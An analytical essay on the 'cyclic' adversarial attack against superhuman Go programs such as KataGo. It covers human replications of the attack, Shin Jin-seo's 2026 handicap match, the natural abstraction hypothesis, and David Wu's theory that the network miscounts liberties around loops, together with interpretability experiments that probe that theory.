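| Opponent | Inner group or frame of the ring in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005, with nine handicap stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

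In the KataGo game, Pelrine arranged the stones by move 95 so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. An observer judging each move on its own would have found nothing wrong with this one. At the same point in the Leela Zero game, he passed up a safe connecting move to try for the encirclement. This left a weakness, and even after he closed the wall, Leela Zero could have survived by capturing one of the groups that formed it, but it didn't.

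JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, was the strongest program then available to play on the KGS server, where it was ranked 9 dan. Pelrine won 14 of 15 even games against it under the server's normal conditions. In the other game he also captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave it three, five and nine handicap stones and won each time.

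Pelrine played the attack imperfectly in the nine-stone game. Setting up the inner group was slightly harder because the program's handicap stones already surrounded it. By move 141 he had closed his wall, but it had many defects, and the program could easily have made a living group inside it or captured key stones. A competent human would have punished this, but Pelrine could take the risk because he had good reason to expect that the program wouldn't.

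Pelrine beat Leela Zero less reliably than JBXKata005, winning six of nine games when Leela Zero used 4,096 visits.

Unlike the trained adversary, Pelrine could not consult a copy of KataGo's network in any of these games. A person could hardly have reproduced the adversary's wins on other boards against other programs if those wins had depended on particular sequences of moves, or on patterns of stones that happen to cause errors in one network. A short verbal recipe works, which suggests that the programs misjudge a broad family of positions that people can recognise and describe.

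### Other players, and Ke Jie's account

Others soon repeated Pelrine's results. Wang and colleagues list independent human wins with the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two other Go programs, Sai and FineArt. In the discussion below the LessWrong explainer, Tony Wang pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone handicap. The same user had posted test positions with rings that Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, misjudged. A misjudged test position is weaker evidence than a win, because an opponent may not be able to steer the program into that position in a game.

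Commenters also disagreed about who deserves credit for these wins. One called it misleading to say simply that people beat KataGo, because a training run with a large computing budget had found the strategy. The explainer's author compared this to a chess player whose computer finds a flaw in an opponent's favourite opening. If the player uses that flaw to win, the player has still won the game.

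That is a fair answer about the match score, but the objection still matters for comparing what people and programs can distinguish. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and analyzing games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their work. People could judge such a ring correctly once it was on the board, but that didn't lead them to suspect that KataGo couldn't do the same.

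Ke Jie, the Chinese professional who lost 0–3 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, described a similar way of winning in a livestream in August 2026. According to Sanyan Caijing's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that people can now more or less beat the best programs by playing dumb, which exploits a bug and doesn't require real strength. He said that researchers first set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found that they too could win with messy, confusing moves, even while giving the program nine stones. He also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug at the time, though he had earlier doubted that he could win even with a three-stone handicap.

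The weak programs and the nine stones strongly suggest that he meant the cyclic attack, although the article doesn't mention rings. His claim about AlphaGo is a guess, since nobody played those games. Pelrine's moves may look foolish, but they follow a plan. Playing strangely isn't enough by itself, because none of the hand-written strategies that Wang and colleagues tried worked well once KataGo had as few as four visits.

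### Shin Jin-seo's match without the exploit

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (Kang, 2026) describes the match as a best-of-three with two handicap stones in each game.

| Date | Handicap | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Two stones | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 19 July | Two stones | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
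| 21 July | Two stones | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Lee (2026) reports the result of the first game in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

None of these reports mentions a captured ring, and their descriptions of Shin's wins suggest ordinary play. In the second game he chose the "flying dagger", a long and complicated opening sequence that settles a large part of the board early and leaves the program less room to catch up. The newspaper gives this use of space as the reason for his choice. Programs used to mishandle the opening, but Tony Wang had noted in the LessWrong discussion that developers had since fixed the problem in top programs such as KataGo, so Shin was probably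 not exploiting a known weakness. KataGo attacked hard in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the third game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting.

Shin's approach was nearly the opposite of the cyclic attack. He tried to keep a lead by avoiding fights, while Pelrine deliberately starts one with a weak group in the program's territory. Shin's wins were also close, whereas a program whose ring is captured usually resigns or loses by a very large margin.

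PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* overstates Shin's achievement by calling him the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine and others had beaten it more than three years earlier. Cheon (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, claims only that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and notes that he had a two-stone handicap.

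### Nine stones and two stones

Handicaps normally add up, roughly. If one player can give a second nine stones, and the second can give a third two, the first should be able to give the third about eleven. Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo-based program nine stones and won. KataGo gave Shin, the best player in the world, two stones and lost narrowly. If these results measured strength, Pelrine could give Shin around ten stones, but in an ordinary game between them Shin would give stones to Pelrine.

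The two-stone result measures how much better KataGo plays over a whole game. The Yangcheng Evening News puts the value of two stones at about 17 points, and the Hong Kong Economic Journal reports that Shin's estimated lead at the start of the third game was 18.5 points. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. KataGo gained roughly 12 points on him in one game and 7 in the other, presumably through many slightly better moves, but it needed 17 or 18 to catch up. These gains may understate the difference in strength, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to keep the position simple.

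Pelrine's nine-stone win depended on one very large mistake by the program. If White captures a ring and takes over the area around it, and together they cover 60 points, Black loses 60 points and White gains 60, so the score difference changes by 120. An attacker can therefore give away a large head start and still win if the capture is worth more than the head start and the extra stones don't spoil the set-up. In Pelrine's one loss to JBXKata005, the capture succeeded but was not worth enough to win the game.

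The nine-stone handicap gives an idea of how much damage the program's error can do. The two-stone handicap is an estimate of how far KataGo is ahead of the best human player when neither side makes such an error, though three games are too few to make it precise. Shin told Edaily, in *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), that he would like to try again on less favourable terms.

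## The view that the programs lack a concept beginners have

Go programs that outplay every professional can still lose a group that a novice would have saved, so they seem to lack something the novice knows. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that this missing knowledge is very basic. Liberties, live groups and dead groups are fundamental to Go, and the explainer's author recalls that improving at the game mostly meant getting better at recognising and handling them. Go also has few concepts overall, so the author had been "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors would learn them robustly. Instead, the programs learned "something pretty similar", which was good enough in training but failed under attack.

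Beginners learn these ideas almost at once. The tutorial that contains KGS's *Living Groups* covers liberties in lesson 4 of 14, captures in lesson 5, and living groups in lesson 9, all before the lesson titled "Play Go!".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the attack paper, told a US Senate subcommittee that the attack is a legal style of play that "would cause no difficulty to a human opponent" (Russell 2023, *Written Testimony*). He overstated the case when he added that an average player could win with it, since Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur. He concluded more cautiously that deep learning systems that look superhuman may sometimes not be, because they may fail in situations unlike their training data.

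Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic about current AI, writes in *David beats Go-liath* that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo deeply understood Go or was relying partly on massive data, and that deep learning does not by itself bring "conceptual depth". But a program could have a concept and still fail in strange situations, just as people who know what a liberty is still miscount in a messy position. To show that a concept is missing, one would have to show that the errors follow a pattern and that people who have the concept avoid those errors.

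Tseng and colleagues come closest to showing that the programs lack a concept beginners have. They write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn", even after training on many examples in which that feature decides the game. They also propose a standard for comparing programs with people. An all-knowing observer picks moments in a game at which a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The program fails if the person would consistently and intentionally do much better. The word "intentionally" excludes beginners who sometimes save themselves by accident when they waste moves capturing stones that are already dead.

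Every program they tested fails this standard. They judge that an amateur would find the right defence virtually 100% of the time, since against the main cyclic attacks the defender only has to capture the weak group inside the ring before the ring is captured. The standard is a little generous to the amateur, because the observer has already picked the moment when a defence is needed. The evidence comes from how the programs play and evaluate positions, so it shows that the programs don't use the feature properly, but their networks might still represent it internally.

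### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The LessWrong explainer calls the attack "a point against the natural abstraction hypothesis", which John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction here is a short summary of a complicated system, keeping only the information that matters elsewhere. For example, a gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but predicting what the gearbox will do requires only the gear's angle of rotation.

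Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself can hold all the information that is relevant far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

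If all three hold, an AI system will tend to share people's concepts without anyone building them in, which would make it much easier to tell the system what people want.

Go casts some doubt on the third claim. One experiment Wentworth proposes is to train an agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions and then look for those abstractions in what it has learned. KataGo is close to such an experiment, though nobody designed it as one. A liberty count is a good example of an abstraction because, in a simple capturing race, it can summarize the positions of forty stones. The rules define it exactly, and it directly affects who wins.

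One commenter on the explainer takes the hypothesis to mean that natural abstractions are attractors, so learners that start anywhere nearby end up at the same concept and don't settle on slightly distorted versions of it. KataGo seems to have settled on a distorted version. Its concept of a liberty matches the real one almost everywhere in normal play, but an opponent can steer the game into positions where the two differ. The commenter argues that if the distorted concept is as easy to learn as the real one, it makes little sense to call the real one natural.

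### Three candidates for what is missing

Whether the programs lack a beginner's concept depends on which concept is meant. Tseng and colleagues' wording suggests the concept of a loop, and the misjudgments do depend on loops. KataGo's developer David Wu, writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, reported that the trouble is specifically with groups that wrap back on themselves, not with large capturing races or kos in general. But small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no difficulty.

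But beginners have no special concept of a loop either, and they don't need one. They know what connected stones and liberties are, and both definitions apply to a ring just as they do to a line. A beginner who loses count going around a ring can put a finger on the first liberty and start again. So loops may be where the programs go wrong, but not the concept that people have and the programs lack.

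Experienced players have a name for one related shape, the two-headed dragon, and it shows that people use shortcuts too. A group normally needs two eyes to survive, and an apparent eye is false if the opponent can force the owner to fill it by threatening part of the surrounding wall. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited version of an interview on the *All Things Go* podcast, Wu describes the usual shortcut, which is to treat an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This generally works because enemy stones there cut the wall into separate groups, each of which needs another eye.

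The shortcut can fail on a loop. *False eyes and snakes*, a page of examples from professional games, distinguishes eyes that only look false locally from eyes that are false. If the stones on either side of the eye connect the long way round, the enemy stones at the corners don't separate them, and the eye is real. Even when the wall consists of separate groups, all of them can live if each touches at least two of the shared eyes. A two-headed dragon is alive even though it appears to have two false eyes.

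The page lists just five professional games, from 1967 to 2019, in which a group's life depended on an eye of this kind. According to Wu, people can misread the shape at first and ask why the group isn't dead, but usually pick up the idea quickly once someone explains it. Programs were known to misjudge two-headed dragons some years before the cyclic attack.

The exact concept of a liberty is a better candidate. Beginners have this concept, and it fits the explainer's suggestion that the programs learned something similar but not the same. It also fits Wu's theory that the network counts some liberties more than once around a loop. However, the two-headed dragon is mainly a problem about eyes. A program could count every liberty correctly and still apply the diagonal shortcut where it doesn't work, so a flawed concept of liberties probably doesn't explain all the errors.

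Third, and more generally, the programs may not have learned that a group's shape affects its safety only through things such as how many liberties and eyes it can have. Two rings with the same liberties, eyes and prospects of escape are equally safe, however different they look.

The best evidence for this view comes from Tseng and colleagues' attempt to harden KataGo over nine rounds, training it in each round against the latest adversary. The attacks all used rings, which varied in size, location and especially the group inside. These differences are subtle to people and hardly affect how difficult they find the defence, but what KataGo learned from some rings did not seem to carry over smoothly to others. A player who judged rings by liberties and eyes would have had much less to relearn.

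These results suggest that people's advantage lies less in recognising a ring than in being able to fall back on a definition when they doubt a shortcut. Bram Cohen makes a similar argument in *The weakness of AI Go programs*, where he says that a person can work out the local tactics in one part of the board and use the result to revise their view of the whole position. Go programs look ahead, but they have no comparable way to feed a local result back into their judgment.

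Cohen adds that people can treat separate areas separately. If three areas each contain a fixed sequence of four moves, a person reads three short sequences and adds up the results. A search that treats every order of play as a different line could face up to

$$\frac{12!}{4!\,4!\,4!} = 34{,}650$$

ways of combining them. Real programs avoid most of these, but the example shows why a count that takes a person seconds can lie beyond the depth of a large search.

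If concepts must work in unfamiliar cases, it is fair to say that the programs lack the exact concepts of a liberty and an eye and have good approximations instead. People often use approximations too, but unlike the programs, they can check them.

### A few bugs or a wide field of errors

The LessWrong explainer leaves open how bad this is. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, "just with one or two bugs" that some extra training could remove. Or it might have "a huge field of miscalibrations", so that someone can always train a new adversary with a new exploit no matter how many problems the developers fix. The second case would be very worrying, according to the explainer.

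If the program has only a few bugs, training on some rings should fix its judgment of rings it has never seen, and new adversaries should find little to exploit. If the errors are widespread, the program should still misjudge nearby positions after each repair, and new attacks unrelated to rings should turn up.

Several observations suggest that the programs' errors come from a small number of underlying faults. A poster in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* writes that all the programs "share the same misgeneralization" about the life and death of groups, which would be a strange coincidence if each program had its own scattered errors. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found against hardened programs were also cyclic. In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that after training on added examples, KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the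 positions it used to get wrong.

Tseng and colleagues' "gift" attack is evidence on the other side, because it needs no ring of stones. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids it, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. KataGo's network had trained under superko, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift would gain KataGo nothing even if the rule didn't apply. This looks like a separate fault from the one that ring attacks exploit, though the gift attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

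Wu also said on the podcast that the problem with rings is not fully solved, because rings can combine with everything else that can happen in a capturing race. The two sides may share only some liberties, their eyes may be large or small, there may be a ko, and three or four groups may be involved at once. Added examples cover most combinations, but some large ring in some race will still fool the network. Cohen likewise thinks the exploits reflect limits in how the programs work, rather than "a single silly little problem which can be patched over".

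The evidence fits neither of the explainer's two cases exactly, partly because they combine the question of how many kinds of mistake there are with the question of how far a correction spreads. There seem to be few kinds of mistake, and those involving rings are by far the most important. When a programmer fixes a counting routine, every count that uses it becomes correct, but a network that learns from examples may improve only on the kinds of ring it has seen. Removing a single kind of mistake can therefore still take many examples.

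### What a defender of natural abstractions can reply

Wentworth's hypothesis is that different learners will use *approximately* the same abstractions, and a way of judging groups that is right in nearly every natural game is approximately right. The Go attacks are therefore consistent with the hypothesis, but allowing for approximation makes it less useful. Wentworth hoped it would let people specify their concepts "precisely and unambiguously" to a machine, and the attacks show that an opponent can win by looking for positions where two nearly identical concepts differ.

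A stronger defense is that the deciding cases are rare. lightvector estimates that a naive way of judging groups works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, and that many of the remaining groups live anyway, by luck. In the comments on the explainer, Wu argues that two simple abstractions fit such data almost equally well, so a small difference in how easily a network can compute them decides which one it learns. On this view, KataGo's failure is little evidence of which abstraction a learner would acquire if its experience included enough loops to distinguish the two.

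The comparison with beginners is also less direct than it seems. Beginners learn the definition of a liberty from a teacher or tutorial and apply it, rather than discovering it by watching thousands of games. KataGo is given markers for groups with up to three liberties, but it has to learn to recognize larger counts from game results. Testing whether people and networks arrive at the same concept from experience would require people who had never been told the definition.

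Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state the idea more exactly in *Natural Latents*. They consider two ideal reasoners who make the same predictions about their environment but may explain it with different hidden variables, and prove that under simple conditions one reasoner's variables can always be translated into the other's. The theorem assumes that the predictions match, but KataGo and a competent amateur predict different outcomes for the same ring. The Go attacks therefore don't contradict the theorem, and it doesn't guarantee that the variables can be translated in such positions.

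One commenter took the attack as evidence *for* natural abstractions. A possible reason, according to the explainer, is that the adversary could have won with moves that merely looked slightly inferior, without any plan that a person could identify. Instead it found a strategy that people can describe in terms of live groups and capturing races, which suggests that these ideas reflect something real about the game. That supports Wentworth's first two claims more than his third, since KataGo trained on the same game and learned a flawed version of these ideas.

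The strongest of these replies is that rings are rare in training, and it can be tested by making them common. If networks then learned a way of judging that worked for every kind of ring, the original failure would be better evidence about the training data than about the concept. The uneven learning that Tseng and colleagues saw counts somewhat against this reply, but their program was already fully trained when rings became common in its training, and a network trained on them from the start might learn differently.

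## The view that the network miscounts liberties around a loop

David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks it makes these errors because its network adds up liberties along connected stones. This method gives the right total for almost every group but counts the same liberties repeatedly on a large loop. If he is right, KataGo has a good approximation of the concept of a liberty, and the attack works by producing the one kind of shape where the approximation fails. Experiments on edited positions closely link the errors to loops, but it is much less certain that the network counts this way.

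### Passing totals from stone to stone

Wu's fullest account is in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Information in a convolutional network moves only one point on the board per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. Layers don't share weights, so each one has to learn separately how to pass the information on.

The input doesn't mark groups with more than three liberties, so the network has to learn its own way to count them, and Wu thinks running totals are a natural method for training to find. Suppose a stone in the middle of a row has an empty point to its north, the stones to its east have three liberties, and the stones to its west have one. The next layer can pass a total of four to the western neighbour and two to the eastern one. The stone's own estimate for the group is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is correct.

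This also works for groups that branch, because every branch has an end and the totals from different branches add up where the branches meet. A large loop has no end, so a total passed around it returns to where it started and the same liberties are added again, because a bare number doesn't record which stones it has already covered.

In an earlier forum post as lightvector, Wu described the method as walking along a group in every direction and counting eyes, liberties or both until each direction runs out. If the network counts two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, it treats the group as safe. Wu called this an oversimplification, and wrote only that such networks learn "one wrong algorithm or another" for judging groups. Double-counting eyes matters because a group with one real eye is usually in danger, but looks permanently safe if that eye is counted twice.

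In a further comment on the explainer, Wu compared two definitions that a network might approximate. The exact one collects all the empty points next to the group and counts each of them once:

$$L = \Big|\bigcup_{s} A(s)\Big|$$

where $s$ runs over the group's stones and $A(s)$ is the set of empty points next to stone $s$. The other definition is a sum that moves from stone to stone:

$$T(s,p) = |A(s)| + \sum_{q \neq p} T(q,s)$$

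Here $p$ is the stone from which the count reached $s$, and $q$ runs over the other stones of the same colour next to $s$, so the count never goes straight back to $p$. Wu adds a penalty for empty points that the group touches from several sides, since the sum would otherwise include them more than once.

The first definition is more elegant, but the second is easier to compute because it needs less memory. To make the second definition exact, the network would have to record every stone and point it had already visited. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore connected points and forget to check which ones it has already visited. The code then works on branching structures but fails on loops. Wu wrote that he was proposing this explanation "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

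### A row and a ring of 20 stones

A toy model shows how large the error could become. Number the stones of a group in order and let $a_i$ be the number of liberties credited to stone $i$, with each liberty credited to only one stone. The total that leaves stone $i$ in one direction after $t$ steps is

$$R_i(t) = a_i + R_{i-1}(t-1)$$

and all totals start at zero. A second set of totals moves in the other direction. The estimate at any stone is its own $a_i$ plus the two totals that reach it.

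Suppose 20 stones form a straight row with five liberties in all. A stone in the middle has nine stones on one side and ten on the other. After ten steps, the totals from both ends have reached that stone, and the estimate there is five. Further steps don't change the estimate, because there are no stones beyond the ends.

Suppose the 20 stones form a ring, again with five liberties. After 20 steps, the total in each direction has gone around the ring once and includes five liberties, so the two directions together give ten. After 40 steps, each direction gives ten, so the estimate is about 20. It can be one higher at a stone with a liberty of its own.

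| Steps | Estimate at the middle of the row | Estimate on the ring | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | about 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | about 10 | 5 |
| 40 | 5 | about 20 | 5 |
| 80 | 5 | about 40 | 5 |

In general, after $t$ steps the estimate for a ring of $n$ stones with $L$ liberties is about $2tL/n$. Stopping early would not solve the problem, because a stone at the end of the row needs 19 steps to receive the full count, and 19 steps are enough to count nearly every liberty on the ring twice. KataGo's 2022 network has 40 blocks, and in the design that Wu published each block contains two of these convolutions, so the network has room for about 80 steps.

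An error of this size would explain why KataGo doesn't defend. Suppose Black's ring has five liberties and the white wall around it has eight, with no eyes or shared liberties to complicate the race. Black is three liberties behind and needs to defend. If the network's estimate for the ring is 20, Black seems to be 12 ahead and can safely play elsewhere.

The toy model repeats one identical step, whereas the network's layers can each do something different, and later layers may discard or correct what earlier ones computed. The network's estimate also doesn't have to keep growing. A group with 20 liberties and a group with 40 are both very safe in nearly every game, so training does little to make the network distinguish them.

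The model also leaves out global pooling, which two or three blocks use in the original design. Pooling lets information cross the board in fewer layers, but an average over all the stones doesn't by itself show which liberties belong to which group.

The toy formula also fails to explain why KataGo correctly judges small loops, such as the stones around an eye. By the formula alone, these would be the worst case, because a total can go around them more often. Wu answers that a few layers are enough to cover a whole small loop, that small loops turn up constantly in training, and that the network needs to recognise them anyway to count eyes. His hypothesis therefore requires the network to use two methods, recognising short loops as shapes and adding up liberties over longer distances.

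### Why training would leave the error in place

Wu also argues that the error rarely matters. He guesses that large loops whose safety is unsettled occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. A more complicated method of counting would use some of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, but would improve the predictions in almost none of the training games.

The argument can hold even if KataGo encountered rings in training. By the time of the attack, it had played more than 50 million games against itself. If one in a thousand of those contained a ring, that would be more than 50,000 games. But the other 99.9% also adjusted the network's weights, and the simpler method works in those games.

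Wu found some support for his estimate when he started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions that already contained rings. In two months, with a few tenths of a percent of games starting this way, the network's predictions for many such positions changed dramatically and were still improving. He infers that rings must have been much rarer than that in the earlier training games. According to Wang and colleagues, the share was only about 0.08% at first, slightly below Wu's upper limit for the natural rate. However, the comparison isn't exact, because Wu chose the added positions by hand and included the same ring with different numbers of liberties. The network probably learns more about rings from a game that starts from such a position than from an ordinary game in which one forms.

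Wu was over 70% confident that convolutional networks combined with scarce data are the main reason for the failure, even if his description of the counting method is wrong in its details or other effects also contribute. He tried test positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent program modelled on AlphaZero), and all three badly misjudged the rings. An accident in KataGo's training is therefore unlikely to explain the failure. The tests don't separate the effect of convolution from that of scarce data, because all of these programs used convolutional networks and learned from self-play. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues later found that theirs also falls for ring attacks, which is evidence that convolution isn't a necessary part of the cause.

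### Breaking the loop while keeping the inner group surrounded

The explainer had questioned whether Wu's theory was a complete explanation, because KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supported his theory. If KataGo handles inside liberties well when there is no large loop and consistently fails when there is one, the loop must cause the failure.

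He illustrated the point with three types of position. In type A, one group forms a closed ring around an enemy group, and KataGo misjudges the position. In types B and C, an enemy group is also surrounded, but the surrounding stones don't form a closed ring, and KataGo judges the position correctly.

A gap in the ring would usually let the inner group escape, which would change the position tactically. Wu avoided this by using a crosscut, in which two black and two white stones fill a two-by-two square with each colour on opposite corners, so neither pair is connected there. The ring no longer closes, but the inner group still can't connect to the outside. Wu reports that in many positions the misjudgment disappears when he makes this edit and leaves the other tactically important features unchanged.

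He also found that KataGo made the same errors whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. This rules out the simple explanation that KataGo misses liberties inside a ring. It is consistent with the use of running totals, which would go wrong in either case.

Wu did not publish a list of these positions or say how often the edit failed to help, so his report is an expert's summary of what he saw, and we can't calculate a precise success rate from it. But he knows the program better than anyone, and the results of more formal experiments by Wang and colleagues are consistent with his.

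### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues built pairs of boards in which the ring is closed on only one board. They made the smallest edits they could, such as changing the colour of one stone or moving a stone by one point. The important facts about the game are the same on both boards, including which groups are alive, how many liberties they have and the best next move. They then compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer on the way to its final output, between the two boards.

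| Position | Edit | The ring | Standout channels at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand | Two adjacent stones change colour | Dead | Clearly different |
| From a game between a person and KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead | Clearly different |
| Adapted from a game against the adversary | One stone moves by one point | Alive | Different, but more faintly |
| Control, derived from the same game | The latest move differs | Already broken on both boards | Nothing unusual |

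For the first two pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This fits Wu's theory particularly well because the real number of liberties is the same on both boards. A correct count would give no reason for the evaluations to differ, but a network that added up liberties along the stones would get a much larger number on the closed ring.

The researchers compared nine versions of the network to separate the effects of ring training from ordinary training. One was the 2022 network that the adversary had originally attacked. Four were older and four were newer, at roughly equal intervals, and only the two newest had trained on the added ring positions. All nine evaluated the boards without search.

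On a position with a closed ring, the two networks with ring training differed much more from the 2022 network than the other six did. All the networks were similar up to about layer 11. The newest one then gradually diverged from the rest, and the gap became pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues infer that KataGo goes wrong in its later layers.

If totals had to travel around a ring, we would expect the error to appear late. Information can move a little over 20 points by layer 11 and a little over 40 by layer 21, which corresponds to one and two trips around the ring in the worked example. This match is only weak evidence of double counting, because any method that uses information from the whole ring would need enough layers for that information to arrive.

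The clearest differences were at layer 26. Each layer of this network has 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. Two channels in layer 26, which the researchers call M4 and K15 after their places in the diagram, differed over the entire board, both when the researchers compared the 2022 network with the newest one on the same closed ring and when they gave the 2022 network both boards of a pair. Ring training therefore changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the loop did.

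The control pair is the best evidence that the channels respond to loops. If M4 and K15 reacted to any small edit in that part of the board, they should have stood out in the control pair too, and they didn't. The researchers tested only one control pair and three pairs with a ring, but the same two channels out of 256 would be unlikely to stand out in all three if the loop had nothing to do with it.

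The two channels may instead reflect KataGo's evaluation of the whole game, which changes along with the loop in the first two pairs. Any channel that helps to represent who is winning would change too, even if the mistake happened much earlier in the network. The faint difference in the third pair fits this explanation, because the ring there is alive on both boards and closing it probably has less effect on KataGo's evaluation. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the difference is faint because the false impression of safety adds little when the group really is safe.

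The channels change over the whole board, which also suggests that they carry a result rather than the count itself. Totals that pass from stone to stone would show up mainly on the ring. A change that appears everywhere at once looks more like the effect of a global pooling block, which adds the same amount to a channel at every point. The researchers warn that the channels may not be the root cause but only the place where its effects are strongest, since other differences appear in earlier layers.

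The experiments show convincingly that closing a loop can change KataGo's judgment when nothing else important changes, but several faulty methods would produce the same results. The network might count liberties twice, or eyes, or both. It might also have learned that a group which completely encloses an enemy group is usually safe, as it is in ordinary games. That rule involves no counting, but it would fail on the same closed rings and stop applying when a crosscut divided the surrounding stones.

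### Board size

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, with KataGo using 8,192 visits per move. The adversary set up rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12, which is further evidence that its wins depend on the rings.

The adversary built no rings on smaller boards, so its games don't show whether KataGo judges rings correctly on those boards. Lack of space may be one reason it built none. A ring around a three-by-three area has 16 stones, and a complete wall around that ring is seven lines across, which leaves two lines for everything else on a 9-by-9 board. The adversary also had little practice, because boards smaller than 12 by 12 made up only 11% of its training games. Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, though, since the pass adversary won on boards of every size.

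Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer program misjudges rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. The first test used a different program, but the result suggests that the 12 by 12 limit comes from the adversary's ability to build a ring, not from a network's tendency to misjudge one. The board sizes are therefore little evidence of how the network counts. Wu's theory does predict a ring length below which KataGo recognises rings as shapes and judges them correctly. To find that length, researchers would need to place rings of different lengths on the same board and compare KataGo's estimates.

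### Rings with very few liberties

KataGo's input marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network should not need to count them when a group is nearly out. Older programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured, and Wang and colleagues say these markers have reduced the problem in KataGo. If miscounting were KataGo's only problem with rings, it should detect the danger by the time a ring is down to three liberties.

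KataGo often doesn't detect the danger until the ring is close to capture. In the six short traps described earlier, the ring fell three moves after KataGo's last chance to win. The adversary made only two of those three moves, so the ring probably had about two liberties when KataGo went wrong. The network's input would have marked that number correctly.

The version of Wu's theory that includes eyes can explain this. A group with two remaining liberties is safe if both are eyes, so the network has to determine whether they are. If it counts one eye twice on the way around a ring, it will evaluate the group as safe, which is consistent with the markers.

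One later attack, which Tseng and colleagues call the atari adversary, is harder to explain. They trained it against the version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of hardening. It leaves many of its own stones in atari and gets KataGo to build a long ring that includes several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is a pair of stones facing another pair across a one-point gap. It is normally a very secure connection, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can play in the other.

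The attack ends with a threat to cut one of these joints. KataGo connects it, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the entire ring on its next move. KataGo could have prevented this by capturing one of the many stones in atari. The adversary won 81% of its games this way when KataGo used 512 visits.

Before KataGo connects, the liberty markers could be misleading. They apply only to stones that already touch along the lines, so the two sides of a bamboo joint may have separate markers, and the network would have to compute how many liberties the combined group will have. After KataGo connects, the input marks every stone that the adversary is about to capture as having one liberty. Even a short search should reach that position and find that the ring is lost, because the opponent can capture a group with one liberty on the next move, however many eyes it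 has. Either the network's other signs of safety outweigh the marker, or the search chooses the connecting move for some other reason. Counting liberties or eyes twice doesn't explain the mistake without a further assumption. More search largely fixes it, since the adversary won only 4% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

### Rings with a gap

KataGo also misjudges some rings that aren't quite closed. Wang and colleagues studied games that the adversary lost and found that some of its rings were one stone short. They suggest that the network probably still treats such a shape as a loop, and cite the position at move 189 of the 1,600-visit game described earlier as an example that KataGo misjudged.

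Under the simplest version of Wu's theory, this shouldn't happen, because a total should stop at a one-point gap just as it does at the end of a row. But strong players regard stones as connected if the opponent can't profitably cut through the gap between them. Such stones will live or die together, and a good program has to take this into account. The network may therefore pass its totals across secure gaps as well as along solid lines. The bamboo joints in the atari adversary's rings also contain gaps, which fits this idea.

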